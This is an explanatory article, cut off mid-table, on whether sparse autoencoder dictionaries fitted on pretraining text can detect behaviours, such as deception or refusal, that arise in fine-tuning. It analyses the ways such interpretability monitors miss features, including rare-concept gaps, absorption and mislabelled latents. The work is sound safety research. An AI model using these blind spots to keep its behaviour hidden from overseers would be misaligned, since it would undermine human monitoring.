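# Can dictionaries learned from pretraining text detect behaviors that only appear after fine-tuning?

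## What a learned dictionary is and how it can miss a behavior

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that splits the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts that a person can try to interpret. Training an SAE produces a dictionary, which is a fixed set of directions that approximates the larger model's activity by combining a few directions at a time. The technique descends from sparse coding, which researchers developed for images. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied SAEs to a one-layer language model and listed monitoring for particular concepts among their possible uses. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied them to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic, and found directions that respond to deception, sycophancy and insecure code.

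Researchers often fit these dictionaries on text like that used in pretraining, mostly web pages, books and code. Many behaviors that safety researchers want to detect appear later, when developers fine-tune the model to hold conversations, solve problems or act as an agent. A dictionary fitted on ordinary text may lack the parts needed to describe these behaviors.

### Activations and superposition

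A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe its path as the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. If x is the vector on entering a layer, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the layer computes

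x′ = x + attention(x)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

where the attention step brings in information from other tokens and the feed-forward step processes each token on its own. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. Because layers add to the stream, researchers can treat an activation as a sum of contributions, each along its own direction. A feature, in the sense used here, is a concept that the model itself represents, and the usual working hypothesis is that each feature has a direction.

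Single neurons are poor candidates for these features. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks but left open how far it generalizes to real ones.

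*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case. Two features, each either on or off, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means the first feature is on, −1 means the second is on, and 0 means neither is. This encoding fails only when both features are on and cancel out. If each feature is on independently 1% of the time, a readout with a threshold at zero recovers about 99% of each feature's variance. The best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are. The encoding therefore depends on the features being rare, and recovering them accurately requires a nonlinear readout.

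### How an SAE learns a dictionary

An SAE supplies that nonlinear step. In the standard version, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use as their baseline, the encoder, decoder and training loss are

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The encoder matrix E compares the activation x with n learned patterns, and ReLU sets every negative result to zero. The outputs z₁ to zₙ are the strengths of the n latents, the units of the SAE. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per latent, and adding these directions, each weighted by its latent's strength, gives the reconstruction x̂. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity so that most latents stay at zero on any given token, and λ sets the balance between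 the two. Gao and colleagues replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents and zeroes the rest. This fixes the number of active latents directly and avoids the penalty's side effect of shrinking all the strengths toward zero.

A dictionary is trained to reconstruct the data it is fitted on using few active latents. The loss has no term for concepts or behavior, so a latent may or may not match a feature of the model. Each latent has an encoder pattern that determines when it fires and a decoder direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and one can be right while the other is wrong.

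A learned dictionary is usually described by its L0 and its unexplained variance. L0 is the average number of active (nonzero) latents per token. Unexplained variance is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the average activation, so 0 means perfect reconstruction and 1 means no better than guessing the average. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstructions left at most 35% of the variance unexplained.

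The third number, loss recovered, concerns the model's output. Researchers run the language model with the reconstruction spliced in where the original activation was, and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders (2024)* defines the score as

loss recovered = 1 − (S − M) / (Z − M)

where M is the model's ordinary prediction loss, S is the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, and Z is the loss with the activation set to zero. The score flatters most dictionaries, because zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model and makes Z enormous. Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure. Yet GPT-4 with the reconstruction spliced in predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

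All of these are averages over a body of text, so a direction that matters on one token in a hundred thousand can be missing from the reconstruction with almost no effect on the score. The share of variance a direction explains is also a poor guide to how much it influences the model's output. Shi and colleagues review an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues that split the vectors for various concepts into a small component, holding about 6 to 7% of the variance, and a large remainder. Swapping the small component for that of another concept put the other concept among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when the remainder was swapped. The models were proprietary and nobody has yet replicated the result, but it shows how a dictionary could account for most of an activation and still miss the part that drives the output.

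### Pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues documents fluently but does not reliably follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) turns the base model into a chat model by training it to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs, a person or an automatic grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. RL can therefore strengthen a strategy that no one wrote as an example. These later stages add behaviors such as refusing harmful requests.

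Each stage changes the model's weights, so the same sentence can produce different activations before and after, but the dictionary stays the same unless someone refits it. If tuning creates a new direction, an older dictionary will probably have no latent for it. If tuning only changes when, or how strongly, existing features activate (feature drift), the older dictionary may already contain every direction it needs.

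### Which model, which text, how many latents

Making a dictionary involves three choices that can vary independently, so the common labels "base-model dictionary" and "pretraining dictionary" don't fully describe how one was made.

One factor is which model supplies the activations. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAE on activations from the fine-tuned production version of Claude 3 Sonnet, not its base model, so the SAE could at least have learned what fine-tuning added.

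The text that the model processes while researchers collect activations also matters. A chat model has been trained to refuse some requests, but it seldom has occasion to refuse when it processes web pages. Chat transcripts contain plenty of refusals, but a base model that processes them has had no training to produce them. Here, a "pretraining dictionary" is an SAE fitted on activations from pretraining-like text, whichever model produced them. The length of the text can matter too. Gao and colleagues fitted their SAEs on passages of 64 tokens, far shorter than most conversations or agent transcripts. Still, an SAE fitted on narrow data can sometimes respond to other kinds of input. Templeton and colleagues fitted theirs only on text, and some of their latents, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, also fired on images.

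The last choice is the dictionary's size. Zhang and colleagues give a typical range of 16 to 128 times the width of the model's activations. Bricken and colleagues tried 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons. Templeton and colleagues fitted dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, but about 65% of the latents in the largest never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A dictionary that is too small merges features that tend to occur together, but a larger one is not better in every respect. In *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), going from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents improved reconstruction for every SAE design, but for all except one it also increased the rate at which latents failed to fire where they should.

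When a dictionary misses a behavior, then, any of the three could be at fault, and a fair comparison changes one at a time.

### Three ways to miss a behavior

A dictionary can miss a behavior simply because no latent points along the direction that drives it. Rare features are the most likely to be missed, because a latent devoted to one does little to reduce reconstruction error over the whole fitting set. Korznikov and colleagues, whose experiment Shi and colleagues review, built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions and fitted dictionaries with 3,200 latents. When some features occurred much more often than others, two common SAE designs explained up to 71% of the variance, but only 7 to 9% of the true directions had a latent pointing close to them, and nearly all of those were among the most frequent. Other designs found more, though none found more than 43% in that setting.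 The artificial features were random and unrelated to one another, unlike real ones, so these percentages are not estimates for language models. The bias toward frequent features is still a concern, because a behavior that arises in fine-tuning is likely to be rare or absent in pretraining text.

A dictionary can also reproduce the direction without a dedicated latent, by combining many latents that add up to roughly the right vector. Makelov and colleagues found an example in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct name. A two-valued fact about position was spread over at least ten latents, each active on a small set of prompts with no evident meaning, so someone inspecting the latents one by one would see only fragments of that fact. The training loss can favor this outcome. On artificial data with just two true features, the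 same researchers constructed a dictionary of 1,000 latents with a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

The third possibility is that the right latent exists but fails to fire, or has a label that hides its role. The best-studied cause of a latent failing to fire is absorption. Suppose one latent stands for mammals and another for pigs. Both should fire on a sentence about a pig, but the sparsity penalty applies to both. Building the mammal direction into the pig latent and leaving the mammal latent off lowers the penalty without changing the reconstruction. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, researchers found a latent for words beginning with S that did not fire on "short", while a latent specific to that word carried the information about its first letter. In the same way, a latent labeled "deception" could fail to fire on the kind of deception that a narrower latent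 covers.

A latent can also fail to fire because the encoder is poor. In an artificial test by Bal, 22 latents pointed almost exactly along known features. In a well-trained dictionary, 2 of the 22 never fired when their feature was present, and in a degraded one, as many as 17 never did. Fine-tuning could cause similar failures by shifting activations enough to disrupt the encoder, even if the decoder directions remain usable.

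Labels go wrong for a different reason. People or language models usually write a label after looking at the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. If those passages come from pretraining text, the label describes the latent's role there. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a unit that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "all instances of stop" scored highly for it. In a study of BERT, an older language model, annotators reported patterns in 80% of the sets of top examples for the model's own coordinates and in 82% of the sets for random directions, so a convincing label is weak evidence by itself. Templeton and colleagues similarly warn, about their latents for lying and deception, that a model can represent the concept of lying, or be capable of lying, without actually lying.

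### Three tests of rising difficulty

These failures suggest three questions to ask of any dictionary and any behavior:

1. Does the dictionary reconstruct the model's activity while the behavior occurs?
2. Does it isolate the behavior in a few latents?
3. Would it reveal the behavior to someone who did not know what to look for?

Researchers can answer the first question with unexplained variance and loss recovered, provided they measure both on text where the behavior occurs. Karvonen and colleagues call the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. For example, a dictionary with a separate latent for every possible activation would reconstruct perfectly with a single active latent but explain nothing.

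For the second question, researchers commonly use a sparse probe. They take examples with and without the behavior, pick the one, two or five latents whose average activity differs most, and train a simple classifier on those latents alone. High accuracy means that a few latents track the behavior, but showing that they cause it requires changing the latents and observing the output. A dictionary can do well on this question and still do poorly on the first, easier one. *SynthSAEBench (2026)* compared five SAE designs on artificial data with known features. Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor individual latents, while Matryoshka had the best latents but reconstructed poorly.

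Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six standard benchmarks and found that scores on two of them could get worse as an SAE received more training. Both of these delete latents and check the effect on classifiers. A version of sparse probing that covers 113 datasets was the most reliable, though it did not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. Researchers normally run all six benchmarks on base models, so a good score is not evidence that an SAE captures behavior added by fine-tuning.

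The third question is the hardest because a sparse probe needs labeled examples, which people can label only after identifying the behavior. Without those examples, an investigator has to search a dictionary that may hold millions of latents by reading the latents' labels, looking for unusual activity or comparing one model with another.

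## What decides the contents of a dictionary: theory and evidence from vision

An older dictionary can describe a new behavior only if some combination of its latents matches what the fine-tuned model computes. The text used to fit the dictionary largely determines which latents it has. The basic argument can be worked through by hand, and vision researchers tested parts of it on photographs and animals long before anyone fitted an SAE to a language model.

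### Spanning a direction versus representing it sparsely

Suppose fine-tuning leads a model to use a direction v that it did not use before. A dictionary normally has many more latents than the activations have dimensions, so its decoder directions almost certainly span the space, and some weighted sum of them equals v exactly. An SAE allows only positive weights, but a large dictionary can usually produce v under that restriction too. However, an SAE activates only a few dozen or a few hundred latents on each token, so the number needed to build v matters.

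That depends on how closely the latents line up with v. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are at right angles. Take latents of length 1, all at right angles to one another, and suppose that each has a cosine of 0.3 with v, which also has length 1. The best approximation using k of them gives each a weight of 0.3. By Pythagoras's theorem, its cosine with v is

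√(0.3² + 0.3² + … + 0.3²) = 0.3√k

A single latent has a cosine of 0.3 with v and leaves 91% of v's squared length unexplained. Combining four latents raises the cosine to 0.6, and combining nine raises it to 0.9, which still leaves 19% unexplained. If each latent had a cosine of only 0.1 with v, reaching 0.9 would take 81 latents. The labels of the nine latents would describe nine concepts from the fitting text, none of which need have an obvious connection to the behavior.

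The latents of a real dictionary also overlap with one another. If k latents each have a cosine c with v, and every pair of them has a cosine r, the best combination reaches

cosine = c√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r)

With c = 0.3 and r = 0.1, reaching 0.9 takes 81 latents instead of nine, because the parts of the latents unrelated to v point partly the same way and add up. Overlap can also reduce the number below nine. If the unrelated parts of two latents are exactly opposite, they cancel, and those two latents reproduce v perfectly.

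Whether a cosine of 0.3 is realistic depends on where v comes from. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine of about 0.02, ignoring its sign. Even the closest of 16,000 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.08 with a random v. A cosine of 0.3 therefore suggests that v is related to something in the dictionary. A direction unrelated to anything in it could take well over a hundred latents to build.

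The encoder also has to activate the right latents. In a standard SAE, a latent fires only when its input exceeds a threshold set by the learned offset. Suppose the threshold is 1 and the activation contains only v, with size s. A latent dedicated to v fires once s passes 1. A latent with a cosine of 0.3 to v receives only 0.3s, so it doesn't fire until s passes about 3.3. The encoder may therefore activate none of nine such latents, even if a combination of them would approximate v well.

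### Why rare concepts go without a latent

If a dedicated latent would represent v so much more cheaply, we might expect training to produce one. Whether it does depends on how much the latent would lower the training loss. Suppose a concept appears on a fraction p of tokens, always with size s along its own direction, and no other latent explains any of it. Without a dedicated latent, each appearance adds s² to the squared error. With one, the sparsity penalty makes the best strength s − λ/2 instead of s, and the loss falls by (s − λ/2)² each time. Averaged over all tokens, the saving is

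saving = p(s − λ/2)²

as long as s is larger than λ/2. Below that size a latent saves nothing, however common the concept is. When the penalty is small, the saving is roughly ps², or frequency times squared size.

A dedicated latent for a concept that appears once in 100,000 tokens therefore removes a thousandth as much error as one for an equally large concept that appears once in 100. The rarer concept would have to be about 32 times as large to make up the difference. The latent removes even less error if existing latents already explain part of the concept's direction. Replacing nine weak latents with one strong one also reduces the sparsity penalty, which somewhat favors a dedicated latent. In the example above, the nine strengths add up to 2.7s, compared with s for the single latent. But this reduction also occurs only on the tokens where the concept appears.

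A larger dictionary can represent rarer concepts, but some of its extra latents divide common concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one latent for San Francisco in their dictionary of 1 million latents, two in the one with 4 million and eleven in the one with 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of latents for earthquakes with no counterpart in the smallest.

The same researchers measured how frequent a concept had to be to get its own latent. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods), looked for a latent specific to each, and counted how often its name appeared in a sample resembling the fitting text. In all three dictionaries, common concepts nearly always had a latent and rare ones nearly always lacked one. A concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below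 1/N, where N is the number of latents that ever fired. In the largest dictionary, N was about 12 million. By this rule, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion working latents.

A dictionary may lack latents for much of what the model has learned. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, yet the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The reconstruction can still contain information that has no latent of its own. In the researchers' example, a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State could together identify New York City.

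Suppose 1 in 20 chat conversations contains a refusal and conversations average 500 tokens. Refusals then begin about once every 10,000 tokens, and the rule suggests a dictionary with slightly fewer than 10,000 working latents would have an even chance of including one for them. If refusals of the same kind appear once in 10 million tokens of web text, a dictionary fitted on that text would need roughly a thousand times as many latents for the same chance. The direction of this prediction fits a later finding that dictionaries fitted on chat transcripts represent refusal with fewer latents than dictionaries fitted on web text.

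The exact numbers should not be applied to behaviors. Templeton and colleagues counted single words, whereas a behavior such as adopting a persona might be active on every token of a long response, making it far more frequent than the number of conversations suggests. A behavior could also have a large s. Because the fitting text closely resembled Claude's pretraining data, the researchers could not tell whether a concept needed to be common in the text used to fit the dictionary or in the text used to train the model. This distinction matters a great deal for fine-tuning, because a model may have been trained on thousands of examples of a behavior that never occurs in the dictionary's text. The derivation above covers only the dictionary's text, though the model's training presumably affects s.

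### The same data can give different dictionaries

Frequency does not fully determine a dictionary's contents, because training on the same text does not always produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then matched latents one-to-one between dictionaries to maximize total cosine similarity, once using the encoder patterns and once using the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both matchings and both costhe similarities were at least 0.7.

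For Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, two dictionaries of 131,000 latents shared about 30% of them. For Pythia-160M, a much smaller research model, two dictionaries of about 32,000 latents shared 42%. Training dictionaries from more random seeds increased the overlap only slowly, and with nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of latents still appeared in just one.

Frequency matters here too. The latents that fired most often tended to have partners in all the other dictionaries, and those that fired least often tended to have none. But a sizable group of unmatched latents fired more often than the average matched one. Many unmatched latents were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, while the nearest latent in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in other languages. A single fitting run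 can evidently leave out concepts that a second run on the same data would include.

Overlap depends on several design choices. Dictionaries agreed less when they were larger or had more active latents per token, and more when they were trained longer. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of small GPT-2 dictionaries with that penalty had found more than 90% agreement. The 30% figure therefore describes one setup, not SAEs in general. Such low overlap is still worrying because large TopK dictionaries reconstruct best.

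Suppose a researcher fits one dictionary to a base model and another to its fine-tuned version, and finds that 70% of the latents have no match. This does not show that fine-tuning changed anything, because two dictionaries trained on the same model with different seeds can differ by just as much. A fair comparison needs the mismatch between seeds as a baseline. Similarly, if one dictionary has no latent for a behavior, that is weak evidence that the model has no feature for it.

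The amount of data matters in a similar way. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) fitted dictionaries to between 5 million and 50 million tokens of web text and used the same pairing method to compare each with a reference fitted to 500 million. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B. BatchTopK is a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens, and ReLU is the standard SAE.

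| Tokens used for fitting | BatchTopK: encoder and decoder agree on a partner | BatchTopK: both cosines also above 0.7 | ReLU: both cosines also above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

By contrast, reconstruction was only modestly worse than the reference at 5 million tokens and very close to it by 25 million. Accuracy at detecting known concepts from a single latent was also broadly similar at every amount of data. Someone who checked only these scores would conclude that 25 million tokens were enough, even though more than four-fifths of the BatchTopK latents had no strict match in the reference. The match percentages measure agreement with that one reference, so they are not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's figures for different seeds.

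Individual latents need more data, perhaps partly because some concepts are rare. A concept that occurs once in a million tokens appears about 5 times in 5 million tokens and 500 times in 500 million. Five examples have almost no effect on average reconstruction and provide little training signal.

Ghosh and colleagues also varied which activations they kept while holding the number fixed. Random sampling preserves the frequencies in the text. They compared it with repeatedly picking the activation farthest from those already chosen, which favored unusual and large ones. At 5 million tokens, the average size of the chosen activations was about 29% higher than in the full stream. Changing the mix of data this way made the dictionaries reconstruct less well on average, but their latents scored higher on automated tests of interpretability in 79% of comparisons. They did not test the frequency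 argument's prediction that rare concepts would gain latents.

According to a theoretical result in the same paper, two dictionaries fitted to different amounts of data will converge to the same latents, given enough data, if training finds the best possible dictionary and that dictionary is unique apart from the order of its latents. The second condition is doubtful for real activations. If many dictionaries have nearly the same loss, which one training finds can depend on the random seed.

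Ghosh and colleagues also review two studies that suggest what stays constant. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE latents are similar even across different language models. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to reconstruction and tend to lie in the same small subspaces each time. Training seems to recover the subspace reliably but choose different axes within it. This is less of a problem for reconstructing activity than for finding a behavior in one readable latent, because the behavior's direction may fall between the axes of one dictionary and along an axis of another.

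### How sparse coding found edges in photographs

The experiment that made sparse coding well known is also the clearest demonstration that data shapes a dictionary. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked why many neurons in the first visual area of the mammalian cortex respond to short edges at a particular place, angle and scale. A neuron's receptive field is the part of the image it responds to, along with the pattern it responds to there. They proposed that such neurons might be an efficient way to describe natural scenes.

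Their method treats a small image patch I as a weighted sum of learned elements φ₁ to φₙ, with weights a₁ to aₙ, and minimizes

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, summed over the pixels. The second is a sparsity penalty, where σ sets the scale of the weights and S is a function such as log(1 + x²) or |x|. For a given sum of squared weights, the penalty is lower when the weights are concentrated in a few elements. Together, the two terms are essentially the loss that a standard SAE uses. The main difference is that sparse coding has no encoder. Instead, the algorithm searches iteratively for the best weights for each patch, and after every 100 patches it adjusts the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error.

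Olshausen and Field used 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American Northwest, which they first filtered to even out coarse and fine detail. They began with 192 random elements. After about 400,000 patches, nearly all had become short, oriented edges at various positions and scales, although nothing in the algorithm specified edges. They resembled the receptive fields of real neurons but were somewhat less elongated, with an average length-to-width ratio of about 1.3, compared with roughly 2 in the cortex.

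The experiment also separates the effect of sparsity from that of spanning the space of image patches. Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles that capture as much variance as possible. A full set of 64 components spans every 8-by-8 patch, so it can describe any of them exactly, but most of the components are wave patterns across the whole patch and look nothing like edges. Training the 192 elements on the sparse objective lowered the entropy of their weights, a measure of how much information it takes to specify each weight, from 4.6 to 4.0 bits. It also raised the weights' kurtosis, which is high when most values are near zero and a few are large, from 7 to 20. The reconstruction error with the learned elements was 10% of the variance in the images.

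To check that the elements came from the data, Olshausen and Field also trained the algorithm on artificial images. It learned single pixels from images made of a few scattered bright and dark pixels, gratings from images made of gratings, and small edge patterns from images made of those patterns overlapping. Only the training images differed, since the objective was the same each time. A dictionary fitted to images without edges would therefore have had no edge elements.

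### How dictionaries do on unfamiliar images

A dictionary learned from one set of photographs may still be useful on photographs of other subjects, because they share many edges and other basic patterns. Raina, Battle and colleagues (2007) used this idea in *Self-taught Learning*. Their running example is a classifier that must distinguish elephants from rhinos with few labeled pictures of either. They proposed learning a sparse-coding dictionary from random internet pictures, most of which would show neither animal.

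The method first learns the elements from unlabeled data. It then holds them fixed, finds the sparse weights for each labeled example, and trains an ordinary classifier on those weights. It cut the error rate by 11 to 36% on problems that included recognizing objects, sounds and categories of text. Gains on text were much smaller when the method treated word counts as continuous measurements like pixel brightness, so an unsuitable model of the data can limit transfer.

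This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use a pretraining dictionary on a chat model, because the shared parts need not relate to the labels and the dictionary's data can come from a different distribution. But a classifier can succeed by combining hundreds of weights, so its accuracy is evidence that the dictionary preserves the relevant information, not that any single element represents an elephant. The accuracy may not even be evidence of a good dictionary, since in later image-classification experiments, randomly chosen training examples worked just as well as trained elements when the encoder was good.

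A more direct test compares a generic dictionary with one adapted to its target. Elad and Aharon (2006), in *Image Denoising Via Sparse and Redundant Representations Over Learned Dictionaries*, removed artificial noise from standard test photographs by describing every 8-by-8 patch with a few elements and discarding what was left over. This works because a few edges can describe the picture but not the noise. They compared three dictionaries of 256 elements each:

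- a fixed set of cosine waves, with no training
- a generic dictionary trained on 100,000 patches from unrelated clean photographs
- an adaptive dictionary trained on the noisy picture itself

They scored each result in decibels, where a higher number means less remaining error. Averaged over the test images at all but the strongest noise levels, the cosine waves scored 34.45, the generic dictionary scored about the same, and the adaptive dictionary scored 34.86. That 0.41-decibel gain over the cosine waves corresponds to a mean squared error about 9% lower.

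Adapting the dictionary helped only slightly on most pictures, but the advantage was clear on "Barbara", a photograph with large areas of fine texture. Edges from ordinary photographs match this texture poorly, whereas training on the picture itself provides thousands of examples of it. This is the frequency argument again, and it shows why an average over many ordinary inputs can hide a failure on an unusual one. Making the dictionary larger helped less. On a different picture, increasing the number of elements from 64 to 512 improved the score by at most 0.16 decibels.

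At the highest noise levels, however, the adaptive method deteriorated faster than the best existing alternative, presumably because too little clean structure was left to learn from. Elad and Aharon concluded that one reasonably good dictionary for all images was within reach, but that the best results would need several dictionaries, chosen according to content. Both results concern only reconstruction. Having one element that stands for the texture does not in itself improve a denoising score, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether adaptation would make a particular pattern easier to find.

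### Kittens raised among stripes

Experiments on animals have tested how the visual system develops when its inputs are unusual. In the best-known case, *Development of the Brain Depends on the Visual Environment* (1970), Blakemore and Cooper raised kittens in darkness except for several hours a day inside a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes. When the kittens later entered an ordinary room, they behaved as if they could not see lines at right angles to the stripes they had grown up with. Blakemore and Cooper recorded about 125 neurons in the visual cortex of two of the animals and found none that preferred an orientation within 20 degrees of the one missing from that animal's cylinder.

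This seems to match the frequency argument, which predicts that no neuron will represent an orientation that never appears, because representing it would save nothing. *Influence of Experience on Orientation Maps in Cat Visual Cortex* (Sengpiel, Stawinski and Bonhoeffer, 1999) used a better method and found a less extreme effect. It imaged whole areas of cortex in kittens raised among stripes, instead of sampling neurons with an electrode. All orientations still produced responses, but the orientation the kittens had seen took up to twice as much area as the one at right angles to it.

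The paper concluded that some neurons had changed their preferred orientation toward the stripes. If neurons tuned to the missing orientation had stopped responding instead, they would have left gaps. Experience altered the receptive fields, but a large part of the cortex continued to represent orientations that the animals had never seen. This is probably because some preference for orientation develops before kittens open their eyes, and the striped cylinder only partly overwrote it. An SAE starts from random weights, so if a pattern is missing from its data, nothing else is likely to supply a latent for it. In this respect, the frequency argument should hold more strictly for dictionaries than for cats.

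Sparse coding can reproduce this sort of change. In *Unsupervised Learning Models of Primary Cortical Receptive Fields and Receptive Field Plasticity* (2011), Saxe and colleagues trained several learning algorithms, including sparse coding, on simulations of altered environments. One simulation imitated goggles that let an animal see mainly one orientation, and the learned elements shifted in ways that resembled the changes in real animals. This supports the claim that a system fitted to the statistics of its input will give more of its elements to whatever is common there. It does not show that the brain uses sparse coding in particular, because several different algorithms gave similar results.

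### A change of strength and a change of pattern

Visual neurons also adapt within seconds or minutes, and the effects look quite different from those of rearing. *Adaptation Maintains Population Homeostasis in Primary Visual Cortex* (Benucci, Saleem and Carandini, 2013) reports an experiment in which cats saw rapid sequences of striped patterns, with one orientation much more common than the others. Neurons that preferred the common orientation became less responsive, which kept average activity about equal across the population. Most of the change fit a simple rule that multiplied each response by two factors, one that depended on the neuron's preference and one that depended on the orientation shown. Some neurons' preferences also appeared to shift, but adaptation mainly changed how strongly neurons responded, not which patterns they responded to.

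This is a useful model for feature drift, which adds no new direction. The striped cylinder is closer to fine-tuning that changes the features themselves. A dictionary learned before fine-tuning would perform very differently in the two cases.

If a feature keeps its direction and doubles in strength, the existing latent can represent it by doubling its activation. The reconstruction remains good, and the latent's label may remain accurate. If the feature weakens instead, it can fall below the latent's threshold and disappear from the reconstruction. A researcher could then recover it by adjusting only the encoder.

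Suppose instead that the feature's direction turns by an angle θ. The old latent can then explain at most cos²θ of the feature's squared size, which is 97% for a turn of 10 degrees, 75% for 30 degrees and 25% for 60 degrees. Other latents have to make up the rest, or the reconstruction will lack it. A small turn would therefore barely change the reconstruction error, while a large one would produce the spread of weakly related latents in the first example.

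The comparison with vision covers only some kinds of feature drift. The cats in Benucci and colleagues' study saw the same kinds of pattern throughout, and their neurons' responses varied in strength. Fine-tuning might instead connect an existing feature to a new trigger, so that a feature for fictional villains becomes active when a user asks for medical advice. The old dictionary would contain the right latent, but its label would describe fiction, so nobody would think to check it.

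### Where the comparison with fine-tuning fails

In the image experiments, the thing that produces the data never changes. A camera turns a scene into pixels in the same way whether it points at a forest or at striped cloth, and a dictionary moved from one to the other faces new inputs in a familiar format. An SAE receives activations instead, which depend both on the text and on the model's weights. Write f for the base model's computation up to the chosen layer and g for the fine-tuned model's. For a text t, the old dictionary was fitted on f(t) and must now describe

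g(t) = f(t) + Δ(t)

where Δ(t) is the change that fine-tuning makes on that text. Moving from web pages to conversations changes t. Fine-tuning adds Δ as well, and no photograph of an unusual subject has an equivalent of it. The nearest visual counterpart is perhaps a distorting lens, like the goggles in Saxe and colleagues' simulation. But a lens distorts every scene by the same rule, whereas Δ can be close to zero on nearly all text and large on the few prompts that set off a behavior.

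The success of generic image dictionaries may be too optimistic a guide to how well dictionaries learned from pretraining text will work. Edges recur in photographs of almost anything because almost any scene has objects with boundaries. There is no comparable reason that Δ must be made of parts that a base model already uses on web text. The goals also differ. Denoising counts every unit of squared error equally, so a small error is a small failure, but in a language model the part a dictionary misses may determine whether the model tells the truth, even if that part is small.

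Other differences make the comparison with kittens too pessimistic. Blakemore and Cooper controlled what the animals saw from the time they first began to see, when the cortex is most easily changed. Fine-tuning starts with a model that has already learned from a wide range of text, and it usually changes the weights only slightly. The quickest way to produce a new behavior may be to strengthen or redirect existing features. If so, Δ would lie mostly along existing directions, and the pretraining dictionary could represent it with few features.

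Language models allow a cleaner experiment than vision does. Researchers can run the same text through the base model and the fine-tuned one to measure the effect of Δ with t fixed. They can also give one model both web pages and conversations, which changes t without changing the weights.

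## Reconstruction tests: base-model dictionaries on chat models

The most direct way to compare a base model with its chat version is to fit a dictionary on one and apply it to the other. If the reconstruction stays good, the old dictionary can probably still describe most of the model's activity after fine-tuning. For most of the models tested so far, a base-model dictionary does almost as well as one fitted on the chat model. The size of the gap depends heavily on which score is used and which text the dictionaries are tested on.

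### Swapping dictionaries between models

In July 2024, interpretability researchers ran the first systematic test, using the base and chat versions of three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first version of Gemma 2B. For each model, they trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, at the same middle layer of the residual stream. Both SAEs used text from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, papers and code, so both were pretraining dictionaries and differed only in which version supplied the activations. The researchers then applied each SAE to the other version's activations.

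The table shows results for the chat models. "Responses" are Mistral's own answers to about 50 instructions. All scores exclude a small number of tokens with extremely large activations.

| Chat model and text | Dictionary fitted on | Active latents per token | Loss recovered | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, Pile | chat model | 101 | 99.01% | 69.2% |
| Mistral-7B, Pile | base model | 126 | 98.85% | 60.9% |
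| Mistral-7B, responses | chat model | 168 | 97.67% | 54.4% |
| Mistral-7B, responses | base model | 190 | 97.42% | 49.7% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Pile | chat model | 27 | 95.75% | 76.1% |
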